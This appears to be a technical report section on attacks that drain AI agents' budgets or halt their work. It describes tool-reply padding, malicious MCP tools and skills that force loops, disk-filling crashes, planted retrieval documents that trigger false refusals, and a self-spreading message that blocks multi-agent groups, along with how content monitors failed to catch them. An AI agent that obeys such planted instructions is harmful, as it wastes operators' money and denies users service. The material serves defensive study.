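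Li and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten attack prompts a minute, with a limit of 32,768 output tokens. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so unfinished work piled up. After about 80 prompts, the memory was full and many requests failed. In their tests on private servers, response times rose by up to 100-fold and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal.

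When the attack was repeated on the small server with lower output limits, a limit of 128 tokens kept the server stable, but that is too short for many useful answers. At 256 tokens the server still slowed down markedly, and at 1,024 it did almost as badly as with no limit. A limit of 2,048 tokens, which holds Acme's first call to 5.3 cents, would therefore do little to protect a small server like this one.

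Li and colleagues tried two other defences, this time with a model of 70 billion parameters on eight specialised processors. A detector that stopped repetitive outputs failed after only several tens of attack prompts, because the outputs repeated ideas in varying words. It also slowed the server even before the attack had any effect. Fair scheduling worked better. The server worked on each request for up to 1,024 tokens and then moved it to the back of the queue, so no request could occupy the machine for long. However, honest users with long tasks had to wait repeatedly, and several attackers working together could still congest the queue.

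These delays don't carry over directly to a large provider. The 1% figure in the abstract of *ThinkTrap* comes from private servers, although the abstract mentions commercial services just before it. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries and took care not to disrupt them. Ten long requests a minute can overwhelm four graphics cards, but would be a tiny share of the traffic at a company that spreads its work over many machines. The token counts carry over better because they depend on the model and its output limit, not the hardware.

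An operator that rents its model can still run short of capacity, because its quota is much smaller than the provider's total. On the lowest standard tier described earlier, Acme could receive 400,000 output tokens a minute from Opus 5.5. If Acme limited each call to 32,768 output tokens, 13 calls a minute that reached the limit would exceed the quota, and Acme's other customers would start to get errors. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it would take 196 such calls a minute to exceed the quota.

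## Making an agent pay repeatedly for the same tool reply

A host normally resends each tool reply with every later call in the task, and the operator pays for it each time. An output limit doesn't prevent this because it doesn't restrict the input. An attacker who controls a single tool can therefore make every later call more expensive.

### How the charges add up

Suppose Acme, the fictional car insurer, gives its claims staff an agent that can search repair manuals held by another company. If the model requests searches one after another, the second call to the model includes one search reply, the third includes two and the fourth includes three. The host can't safely discard the first reply because the model may need it for the final answer.

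Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let P be the input of the first call, T the size of each tool reply (both in tokens) and N the number of calls. Leaving aside the model's own output, which the host also keeps, the successive calls have inputs of:

P, P + T, P + 2T, ..., P + (N − 1)T

P appears N times. T appears 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (N − 1) times, which adds up to N(N − 1)/2. So:

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

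Twice as many calls double the first term and roughly quadruple the second.

If a task starts with 2,000 input tokens and each tool reply adds 1,000, three calls use 3 × 2,000 + 3 × 1,000 = 9,000 input tokens. Twenty calls use 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 1,000 = 230,000, which is 115 times the input of the first call and about 26 times that of the three-call task. In the 20-call task, the tool supplied only 19,000 tokens, but the provider charged for 190,000 tokens of tool replies.

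The same growth happens without an attacker. In *Tokens usage on Response API with previous message*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted the token counts for an ordinary nine-turn conversation. The input rose by about 1,000 tokens a turn, from 148 in the first to 8,373 in the ninth, and totaled 37,379. The formula predicts a total within 3% of that, although the added text was questions and answers, not tool replies. OpenAI bills the earlier text as input even when OpenAI, rather than the developer, stores the conversation.

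### What caching changes

Caching lowers these costs. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text in the cache and $0.20 per million each time the host sends that text again, compared with $4 without caching. In the 20-call task, the host sends 21,000 tokens for the first time and 209,000 as repeats. The table prices the input on the assumption that every repeat gets the discount.

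| Calls | Total input tokens | Multiple of the first call | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 4.5 | 3.6 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 20 | 230,000 | 115 | 92 cents | 15 cents |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 2,575 | $20.60 | $1.51 |

Caching cuts the price of the 20-call task by 84%. The task then costs seven times as much as the three-call task, down from 26 times. But the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. Repeat charges make up 28% of the discounted cost at 20 calls and two-thirds at 100.

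The saving from caching varies between models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a cached rate of 10% of the ordinary price for the older Opus 5. On that model, the 20-call task would cost 24 cents with caching and $1.15 without. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 2.5% of the ordinary price for repeats.

An operator can also fail to get the discount. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, a developer reported a six-turn conversation in which, from the third turn on, OpenAI billed almost all the input as newly cached text. In the third turn, 8,500 of the 8,503 input tokens were cache writes, and none were billed at the discounted rate for repeated text. The developer had not misread the usage records, because a cost estimate for 26 runs matched OpenAI's bill to within a millionth of a dollar. A cache setting may have been responsible.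 An operator who budgets for the discount should check its bills to confirm that it is being applied.

### A trusted tool that starts padding its replies

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who controls only the replies of a tool that the operator has already connected. The attacker pads these replies with extra text and adds a reason to call the tool again, such as a claim that the search has more pages of results. The attack works only if the host keeps the padded reply and the model goes on calling the tool, neither of which the attacker controls.

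Zhang and colleagues isolated the first of these in a small experiment. They gave an agent running GPT-5.5 a search tool and a question whose answer was spread over three pages. They never changed the task or the tool's description, and they let the model decide whether to use the tool. In some sessions (single runs of the agent on a task), they added 400 tokens of padding to the tool's first reply or to every reply.

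Padding only the first reply added about 400 input tokens to each of the three later calls, compared with the matching calls in an honest session. Padding every reply added 404 tokens to the first of these calls, 812 to the second and 1,214 to the third, almost exactly as the formula predicts. In total, 1,200 tokens of padding added 2,430 tokens to the bill. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared.

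All eight sessions ended with the right answer, so an employee reading the answers would have had no reason to complain. But the experiment was very small, and Zhang and colleagues had to discard the token counts from two sessions because of unexplained jumps, which left only one session with padding on every reply. The extra 2,430 tokens would cost about one cent on Opus 5.5. The test shows how the repeated charge arises. However, the padding didn't make the agent call the tool more often, and the attack becomes expensive only in longer sessions.

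The main experiment allowed that to happen. Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, some attacked and some ordinary, on models from six families, including GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B. They tried six attacks, which differ in the part of the bill they enlarge:

- Four enlarge the input. The tool's padded replies stay in the context and make every later call longer. The padding may be the same size each time, change its form, or grow as the session goes on.
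- One enlarges the output. The tool's replies are short but ask the model for long analyses and repeated summaries, which the provider charges for at the higher output price.
- One enlarges the number of calls. The attacker controls three tools on the same server, and each tool's reply sends the agent to another one for checking or further detail. For this attack Zhang and colleagues also changed the tools' descriptions.

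They could calculate the cost of 78 sessions, including nine ordinary ones and some on four extra models. The table gives these costs at the providers' list prices, without cache discounts.

| Part of the bill enlarged | Priced sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (four attacks) | 63 | $0.86 | $3.40 |
| Output (one attack) | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 |
| Number of calls (one attack) | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 |
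| None (ordinary sessions) | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

Attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average, about 59 times as much as ordinary sessions. An agent that ran 10,000 attacked sessions a day would cost $8,200 instead of $140. The table is weak evidence that padding the input works better than the other two methods, because it includes only three priced sessions for each of those two. The 59-fold difference is also approximate, because the ordinary sessions used a different task.

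The simplest attack, with padding of roughly constant size, was the most expensive on average, at $1.43 a session. But it failed on Llama-3.3-70B, where all nine sessions ended within two rounds. The attacks that started small and grew kept that model running longer and used far more input. Across models and attacks, total input closely tracked the number of rounds. The models in this experiment are old by late 2026, so we can't tell from it whether newer ones would stop sooner or continue longer.

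An attacker who controls a tool's replies can also use them to make the agent do unauthorised work for someone other than its user, as in an attack called LeechHijack.

### Why a factor of 14,293 says little about money

*Persistent Billable State* reports a maximum amplification factor of 14,293, from a session on Mistral-Large. This factor is the session's total input divided by the input of its first call, so it does not mean that an attack multiplied anyone's bill by 14,293.

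The first problem is that the factor is the total divided by the starting input, so a small starting input inflates it. In the 20-call example, a starting input of 2,000 tokens gives a total of 230,000 and a factor of 115. With a starting input of only 50 tokens, the total would fall to 191,000, but the factor would rise to 3,820. The operator would pay less, yet the attack would look 33 times as strong. The same attack would score lower against an agent with long instructions and many tool descriptions, because that agent's first call is large.

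Ordinary sessions also have high factors because they accumulate tool replies too. On GPT-4o, the median for ordinary sessions was 36 and one reached 209. On Mistral-Large, the ordinary median was 24. The attack that produced the factor of 14,293 had a median of 4,337 on Mistral-Large, which is about 180 times the ordinary median but less than a third of 14,293. On GPT-4o-mini, the same attack had a median of 107.

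Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which attacked and normal sessions completed the same kind of task in exactly four calls. After cache discounts, the attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the normal ones, so on one provider an attack was 12% cheaper than normal use. Fixing the number of calls at four prevents the attacker from prolonging the session, so these results understate the danger, just as the 14,293 figure overstates it.

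Another set of short tasks, with three tool steps each, supports the same reading. Keeping every old reply cost 22% more than deleting them on one provider and 36% more on another, but deleting them made the agent fail most of the tasks that needed them. An operator whose agent normally stops after a few calls can expect padding to add tens of per cent to the cost of a task. Multiplying the cost by 50 or more takes a session that runs much longer than the task requires, which is why limits in the host can work. Zhang and colleagues used such limits to stop all 41 attacks they replayed.

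### Making the model write more

Zhou and colleagues, in *Beyond Max Tokens*, got around the per-call output limit by spreading the output over several calls. They built a malicious MCP server that made the agent call it several times, with a long piece of filler in each request, before it returned the correct result. The server took the same inputs as the original tool, and the user still got an answer. A search program tried many wordings of the tool's text and kept those that produced the most output while still letting the agent complete the task.

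The tests covered six models on two standard sets of tool-using tasks. Runs without the attack averaged between 87 and 1,298 output tokens, while attacked runs averaged between 57,255 and 90,298. The attack succeeded in 76% to 96% of tasks. The OverThink method, which plants a single time-consuming problem, produced at most about 13,000 tokens in the same tests because all its output had to fit into one call.

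The largest amplification factor was 658, for Mistral-Large on one set of tasks. The model wrote 57,255 tokens under attack, the fewest of any case, but its answers without the attack averaged only 87 tokens. ByteDance's Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, at 90,298 tokens, but its factor was 95 because its answers without the attack were longer. An operator who chose Seed-32B over Mistral-Large for its lower factor would therefore have a larger bill under attack.

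Zhou and colleagues also measured the attack's effect on a server that was handling other people's requests. Honest runs used less than 1% of the memory the server sets aside for unfinished requests, while attacked runs used 35% to 74%. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. Honest tasks running alongside the attack slowed by about half on average. On Seed-32B, throughput fell from 4,001 tokens a second to 1,417. The single planted problem barely slowed the server, which suggests that the damage comes from occupying it over many rounds.

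Monitors that look for unsafe content flagged under 3% of the attacked runs. The experiment used simulated tools with fixed replies, and each task needed only one tool, so an agent with a wider choice of tools might behave differently.

### Sending the agent round in circles

An attacker can also keep each call fairly small and increase the number of calls. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* with 14 malicious tools on three MCP servers. Some made the agent repeat a check a growing number of times. Others divided the work into stages, such as analysis and validation, and the last stage sent the agent back to the first. A third group kept adding side tasks, such as considering alternative approaches. Each request looks like reasonable diligence by itself, and the tools needed no search program or other sophisticated engineering.

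They first added these tools to Qwen-Code, a coding agent in practical use, which had 44 honest tools. They measured all input and output tokens on seven programming problems, with and without the malicious tools.

| Model | Tokens without the malicious tools | Tokens with them | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 |
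| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 |

MiniMax-M2 has the highest factor, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. MiniMax-M2 averaged 38 minutes per problem instead of 82 seconds, a delay that a programmer waiting for the result would notice. In several cases the test software stopped the agent before it finished, leaving no output, so the attack on the budget was also a denial of service.

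Many operators should expect a milder result than this test found, because of two features of its set-up. Lee and colleagues describe a small number of malicious tools in an otherwise normal collection, but 14 of the 58 tools in this test, nearly a quarter, were malicious. They also let a session run for up to 1,000 turns, with as many as 20 tool calls in a turn, and a lower limit would have cut off the longest loops.

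With a simpler general-purpose agent, 14 malicious tools among 100 honest ones multiplied token use by up to 14.6. The honest tools didn't weaken the attack, and on one set of programming tasks, adding them raised the multiplier for GLM-4.7 from 7.6 to 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that honest calls between the malicious ones make the repetition harder for the model to detect, so it stops later.

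The effect on accuracy varied by task. On multiple-choice science questions, most models kept nearly all their accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On the programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy, either because they ran out of calls or because the forced revisions broke a correct solution. Monitoring answer quality would therefore reveal the attack only on some tasks.

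Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing words associated with second thoughts, which usually shortens a model's reasoning. The factor still reached 15.4, because the attack increases the number of steps and the suppression only shortens each one.

### A malicious add-on in a real assistant

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested a similar idea using commercial models in a working installation of OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. (This is a different Dong from the lead author of the Engorgio study.) They wrote a malicious skill, an add-on consisting of instructions for the model and a small program. The skill returned real news headlines, but only after several rounds of supposed verification. In each round the agent had to supply a long sequence of numbers and try again if it was wrong.

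An attacker could distribute such a skill by publishing it in OpenClaw's public registry, which had more than 5,700 skills, or by breaking into software that a legitimate skill depends on. The user would still have to install the skill, which is a stronger requirement than controlling the replies of a tool that is already connected.

The abstract of *Clawdrain* reports a six- to seven-fold amplification, based on tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The fuller results cover three models and three versions of the skill, with sequences of 50, 1,000 and 2,000 numbers. The baseline is an ordinary request to the same assistant.

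| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens under attack | Amplification factor | Ordinary cost | Highest cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

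The attack's designers expected the models to write out the long sequences, which would have been expensive. But OpenClaw gives the model access to a command line, and the models wrote short scripts to generate the numbers instead. Gemini never produced more than 1,273 output tokens. DeepSeek started using scripts early, and its consumption hardly changed when the sequence became 40 times as long. In a simulation that offers only the malicious tool, the model can't take this shortcut, so the results may overstate how much output an attacker can force from a real agent.

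Even when the agent avoided the tedious part of the job, the input raised the bill. Each round of verification added text to the context, and the host sent the accumulated text again with the next call.

In the real installation, the longest sequence filled Claude's context. OpenClaw then replaced older messages with a summary, and the agent never returned the headlines. This was Claude's most expensive run, with almost 16 times the output of an ordinary request. Filling the context limits the size of each call, but it doesn't stop the spending.

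Dong and colleagues calculated these costs without cache discounts, so the dollar figures are upper bounds. In Claude's failed run, about 295,000 of the 310,000 input tokens came from the cache. At Anthropic's prices for Sonnet 4.6, where cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual rate, the run would cost about $0.22 instead of $1.01. An ordinary request would cost about $0.055 instead of $0.19, so the attack would still multiply the cost by about four.

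How soon a user would notice depends on how the assistant is running. One attacked Gemini run took nine extra model calls and 56 extra seconds, and someone watching the chat might see the repeated tool calls. But OpenClaw can also run skills on a schedule with nobody present. The activity would then appear only in logs and usage records, and the cost would recur with every run. OpenClaw also includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every model call, even if the agent doesn't use the skill, so a malicious skill with very long instructions could raise the cost of unrelated requests. Dong and colleagues didn't measure the cost of scheduled attacks or of long instructions.

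### Comparing the four studies

Each study counts different tokens and divides them by a different baseline.

| Study | Tokens counted | Baseline | Highest mean or single factor | Tokens used in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input | First call of the same session | 14,293 (one session) | Not comparable, since the first call varies |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output | Same tasks with an honest tool | 658 (mean) | 57,255 |
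| Lee and colleagues | Input and output | Same problems without the malicious tools | 142 (mean) | 6.5 million |
| Dong and colleagues (Clawdrain) | Input | An ordinary request to the same assistant | 16.4 (one model and setting) | 218,697 |

Lee and colleagues' factor is less than a quarter of Zhou and colleagues', but it represents over 100 times as many tokens. Most of those tokens are input that the agent resends as it loops, which is cheap and may qualify for a cache discount. Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens, which are charged at the full price.

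The factors in Clawdrain are low partly because a real assistant's normal requests are already large. OpenClaw sends so much text with each call that an ordinary request to Claude costs 19 cents without caching. With the shortest sequence, the attacked Claude run used 256,792 input tokens, slightly more than the 230,000 in the 20-call example, but its factor is 4.2, compared with 115 for the example. At $4 per million tokens, the Claude run would cost $1.03 and the example $0.92.

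## Stopping an agent's work by crashes, loops and false refusals

Denial of service succeeds when the agent doesn't finish its task, whereas attacks that raise its costs often leave its answer correct. The provider may reject the agent's calls, the host may run out of memory or disk space, or the agent may repeat the same steps forever or refuse a question it could have answered.

### Using up a shared quota

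Everyone on an account shares its quota, so a heavy load on one agent can stop another. Suppose Acme runs its public quote agent and the repair-manual agent used by its claims staff on one account, with a quota of 2 million input tokens a minute for Opus 5.5. Each quote takes two calls totaling 6,200 input tokens. If all input counts fully toward the quota, 100 quotes in a busy minute use 620,000 tokens and leave 1.38 million.

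Suppose an attacker who controls the repair-manual tool pads its replies until each of the claims agent's calls contains 100,000 input tokens. Fourteen such calls a minute use 1.4 million tokens. The two agents together exceed the quota, and the provider starts returning errors. Some customers can't get quotes, although the attacker never contacted the public agent. Without cache discounts, Acme also pays $5.60 a minute for the padded calls.

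Tasks that need many calls fail most often. If the provider refuses 5% of calls at random and the host doesn't retry them, about 10% of two-call quotes fail, compared with 64% of 20-call tasks. Retrying refused calls after a short wait would prevent many of these failures.

Acme could give each agent its own share of the quota. An attack on the claims agent would then stop only that agent, but each agent would have less quota available during busy periods.

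### Filling the host's memory or disk

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for ways to crash the machine that runs the host rather than overload the model.

An agent stores a great deal while it works, including downloaded files, tool replies and the conversation so far. Developers find it hard to predict what the model will need later, so they tend to keep everything. Luo and colleagues sort this material by when the host deletes it:

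- The host may delete it after a single reply. An attacker then has to exhaust the machine with one request, for example by having the agent load an enormous file.
- The host may keep it until the conversation ends. An attacker can fill the memory gradually over many turns.
- The host may never delete it. An attacker can then start as many new conversations as necessary.

One popular agent downloaded files for jobs such as literature reviews. Its developers had limited each download to 30 seconds, which allows roughly 300 MB, and limited the number of turns in a conversation. But the files stayed on disk after the conversation ended, and nothing limited the number of conversations. At 300 MB each, 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk.

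To find such flaws, Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a program that works in two stages. It first reads the agent's source code and lists every place where the agent stores data in memory or on disk. For each place, it works out when the host deletes the data, and it removes from the list any that users can't influence or that already have a size limit.

In the second stage, AgentDoS attacks a running copy of the agent. A language model writes an ordinary-sounding request meant to reach one of the listed places. AgentDoS measures how close the request came to that place and how much memory or disk space it used, then has the language model revise the most promising requests. AgentDoS sends the requests in one long conversation or many new ones, depending on when the host deletes the data. It reports a vulnerability if the agent stops responding.

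Luo and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them, including seven in AutoGPT, six in AgentScope and four in LangFlow. Manual review confirmed all 36, and 15 have received numbers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Searching each agent took about six hours of processor time and $44 of model use. Most developers could afford this, as could an attacker, who would also need the agent's source code.

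The true number of vulnerabilities is probably higher. Luo and colleagues manually checked 103 places, a random 5% of those AgentDoS had not flagged, and found two real vulnerabilities. They report a detection rate of 95% by counting only those two as missed. If the unchecked places are similar, AgentDoS missed about 40 vulnerabilities and found only around half of the total. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the 95% figure is clearly too high.

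The test conditions made crashes easier to cause. Each agent ran with its default settings on the minimum recommended hardware, or with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space where its developers gave no minimum. A server with more disk space would take longer to fill, but it would still crash eventually if the host never deleted anything.

The attacker doesn't need prompt injection, because asking an agent to download and summarise a file is a normal request. The attacker can also fill the disk almost to its limit and then leave, so that the next customer's small request causes the crash. An operator who checks only the last request before the failure will then blame that customer.

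Developers mostly responded with limits on size, time and total storage. AutoGPT now allows 100 MB per download and 1 GB per task, and deletes a task's files when the task ends. Luo and colleagues consider such fixes effective, but note that strict limits can stop legitimate work. For example, a literature review that needs more than 1 GB of papers would fail on AutoGPT.

### Loops with no way out

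An agent can also keep running without making progress. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that nothing in the code would end. Their program reads the code without running it and maps which steps can lead to which others, including links that don't appear in the project's own code because a framework (a ready-made library for building agents) creates them. It then looks for loops that include costly calls or keep adding to the agent's stored text, and checks whether a limit covers the whole loop.

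In this analysis, a maximum number of rounds counts as a limit, but a rule such as "stop when the model no longer requests a tool" does not, because an attacker may be able to influence what the model requests.

The program found 340 possible flaws. GPT-5.5 narrowed these down to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects.

| What lacked a limit | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
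| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Circular workflows | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar steps | 5 | 4 |

One of the flaws was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the host added a request for real output and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. An attacker who found a question that reliably produced empty answers could keep the loop running, and each attempt would make the next call longer.

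Hou and colleagues confirmed flaws in fewer than 1% of the projects. Their search covered only Python projects that used at least one of eight frameworks, and it excluded cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. Their program also missed seven flaws, which they found when they checked the results of two other methods. However, they confirmed the flaws by reading code and did not attack the agents. They showed that nothing would force these loops to stop, but a model will usually end such a loop itself by giving an answer. They did not show how easily an attacker could prevent that.

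Most of the frameworks already offer a limit on rounds, but some developers had left it out or turned it off, and others had put it in the wrong place. For example, a limit on each run of an inner agent does not stop an outer loop from starting new runs. The host can enforce a limit that covers the whole task. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes the host as the last point where software can intervene before a tool runs, but finds that existing MCP defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host.

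Of the 68 flaws, 65 could both run up costs and tie up the model. Nineteen could fill the context, which might end the loop with an error unless the host summarises old messages to make room. Five could use up the operator's quota for an outside tool. In Acme's case, the repair-manual company might start refusing searches while the model provider still accepted calls.

### Instructions that can't succeed

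Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, created a loop by giving an agent a tool description that contradicted how the tools worked. They tested a type of agent that writes a short program to call several tools, instead of requesting them one at a time. This design used fewer tokens and less time on ordinary tasks because intermediate results didn't have to pass through the model. If the program fails, the host sends the error back to the model, which writes a new version.

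The agent had to look something up in a database. The connection tool's description included an instruction to refresh the session immediately after connecting, but refreshing cancelled the connection, so any program that followed the instruction was certain to fail. The agent kept rewriting the program but followed the same instruction each time, and it never ran the user's query. The attack worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Newer models might be more likely to treat the description as suspect after several failures, but the experiment didn't test any.

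Felendler and colleagues call the loop infinite, although the normal workflow they describe stops after a set number of retries. Such a limit would save the operator money, but the user still wouldn't get an answer. They also argue that the attack is more serious for agents that rewrite their programs automatically, because a person has more chances to step in between failures when an agent calls tools one at a time.

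Even a loop that ends can make an agent useless. *OTora*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes attacks that make the agent reason for longer or call more tools, so that its answer is still correct but arrives too late. The attacks on cost use the same technique, but here the goal is delay. If the host has a time limit, the agent may never deliver its answer.

### Planting a document that blocks an answer

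Many agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents and adding the closest matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document can make such a system refuse to answer a particular question, even when it has also retrieved documents that contain the answer.

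An attacker has a more obvious motive for causing a false refusal than a crash. Suppose Acme's claims agent uses online reviews to advise customers on where to have their cars repaired. A garage with terrible reviews could post a review that makes the agent say it doesn't have enough information about the garage. Acme's staff would have little reason to suspect an attack, because language models often decline to answer questions. A false answer would be riskier for the garage, since someone could check it.

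The planted document has two parts. The first repeats the expected question, so that the search will rank the document highly. This worked more than 97% of the time, and none of the documents turned up in searches for the other test questions. The second part makes the model decline. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing it:

- They wrote a direct instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse, which is an indirect prompt injection.
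- They asked another language model to write a passage that would lead to a refusal.
- They used an automated search that started with 50 meaningless tokens and repeatedly replaced one of them, keeping the change that brought the system's reply closest to a refusal.

The tests used six small and medium-sized open models and two document collections, one of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and one of 8.8 million web documents. The automated search blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had previously answered. Direct instructions blocked up to 90% in some settings, but often far fewer when they told the model to refuse on grounds of safety or accuracy. Passages written by another model were usually the least effective.

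The automated search would be hard to run against a live service. It took an average of 160 rounds with 32 new versions in each, so the attacker would have to edit the document and ask the question about 5,000 times. The service would also have to update its document collection after every edit. Limits on each user's requests, or slow updates to the collection, would hinder the search. A direct instruction needs no such search, but it works only if the model follows instructions it finds in a document.

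The attacker also can't easily prepare the document on a different model. In most cases, documents made for one open model blocked fewer than 10% of questions on another, and they never blocked more than 19%. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each, and blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These samples are too small to rank the models, all of which are now old.

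Models with higher scores on a standard safety test were generally more vulnerable to this attack. Shafran and colleagues suggest this is partly because the test rewards reluctance to produce unsafe answers, and the attack exploits that reluctance.

### Turning a safety filter against its users

Operators often put a safety filter in front of the model to reject dangerous requests, but the filter sometimes rejects harmless ones. When Shafran and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro without any attack, it refused to answer a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexual content.

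*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes two ways to cause such mistakes deliberately. An attacker can add text to an innocent user's requests so that the filter treats them as unsafe, or can corrupt the examples used to train the filter. For the first method, the attacker must be able to alter what the user sends, for example by changing the settings of the user's software. The user may not notice the added text, and the filter appears to the operator to be working correctly.

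The attack produces no dangerous content, so a test that measures only how much harmful material gets past the filter won't detect it. The operator also needs to measure how many harmless requests the filter rejects. Like the experiments with planted documents, these date from 2024 and are not a reliable guide to how often the attack would work on current filters.

An attacker may also be able to slow down a safety check that is itself a language model, which would delay every request that passes through it.

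### Messages that spread from agent to agent

Some systems divide a job among several agents that send each other messages. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one message could block a whole group of these agents. The message makes an agent repeat it indefinitely and pass it on to the agents it can contact, which then do the same, so the attacker has to reach only one agent. It doesn't ask for anything that a model would normally refuse as dangerous.

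Zhou and colleagues first tried the attack on groups in which every agent could see the others' messages. They used two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and compared the attack with a simpler one that tells an agent to repeat its last action and to get the others to do the same. The table gives the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten.

| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
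|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

CORBA was clearly better on the first two models, but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In groups of five on AutoGen, it blocked 22% of the GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, while the simpler attack blocked 74%. The paper's claim that CORBA outperforms the simpler attack is therefore too broad for groups that share all their messages.

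It holds up much better when each agent can contact only some of the others. In those systems, CORBA blocked between 57% and 98% of agents and beat the simpler attack with every model and arrangement. The most vulnerable arrangement was a star, in which one central agent communicates with all the rest. There, CORBA blocked at least 92% of agents and reached its full effect in about four turns. In a chain, it blocked 78% to 88% and took about six turns. A system with one coordinator that hands out work to specialists is a star, so this result matters for practical designs.

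Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to monitor the agents' messages for danger. It stopped the attack less than a quarter of the time, probably because its instructions told it to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, and the blocking message contains none of these. A filter for improbable text did no better, because the message reads like normal language.

None of the tested defences counted repeated messages, though this seems an obvious check. It should catch agents that keep sending the same text, but it might miss an attack that changes the wording each time. Long outputs escaped a repetition detector this way in the *ThinkTrap* experiments.

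A limit on the number of turns would eventually stop the messages, but too late to save the task. Some real projects lack even this limit, as Hou and colleagues found in 14 conversations between agents. The CORBA experiments used old models, however, and newer ones might respond differently to the same message.

### Noticing the attack and recovering from it

Quota exhaustion and crashes are easy to notice because the provider returns errors or the agent stops responding. Finding out who caused them is harder. To trace quota exhaustion, the operator needs usage figures for each agent and customer. To trace a crash caused by a full disk, the operator needs to know who stored files over the previous days or weeks, not just who made the last request. An alert when the disk is 80% full would give the operator time to investigate before it fills up.

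The right repair depends on what has run out. The quota refills by itself once the extra load stops. Restarting the host clears its memory, but files on the disk usually survive, so somebody has to delete them. The host may crash again if it automatically resumes the request that crashed it.

An agent stuck in a loop can look like one working on a difficult task. The clearest sign of a loop is a growing number of calls with no new result, such as the same error ten times in a row. The operator then has to choose between retrying and giving up. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounded Autonomy* that retries give the attacker more chances to waste resources, while stopping at once may throw away good work.

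One solution is to divide a task into steps and have the host confirm each one in the company's own records, without relying on the agent's report. If an attack interrupts a later step, the host keeps the confirmed work and tries to resume. Recovery uses tokens from a separate reserve that never refills, so repeated failures can't keep extending the budget. It can still fail if the attack continues, and the method suits only tasks whose progress the host can check.

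False refusals are the hardest to notice because the agent stays up, costs no more than usual and gives a plausible reason. Recording which documents the agent found before each refusal would be more useful than asking it a few standard questions every day, since a planted document affects only the question it targets. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, the planted document was the top search result for 82% of questions on the Wikipedia collection and 50% on the web collection. Once the operator finds and removes the planted document, the agent should be able to answer again.

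*From Thinker to Society* (2026), a review of agent security, distinguishes the collapse of a whole system from the failure of one agent. Restarting only the agent that failed first may not be enough to recover a group, because in the CORBA attack any agent that still has the message can block its neighbours again. The operator would probably have to stop all the agents and remove the message from every saved conversation before restarting the group.

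| Attack | Likely first sign | What restores service | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota exhaustion | Provider errors across several agents | Stopping the extra load | Failed tasks and a larger bill |
| Full memory | Slow replies, then a crash | Restarting the host | Lost unsaved work |
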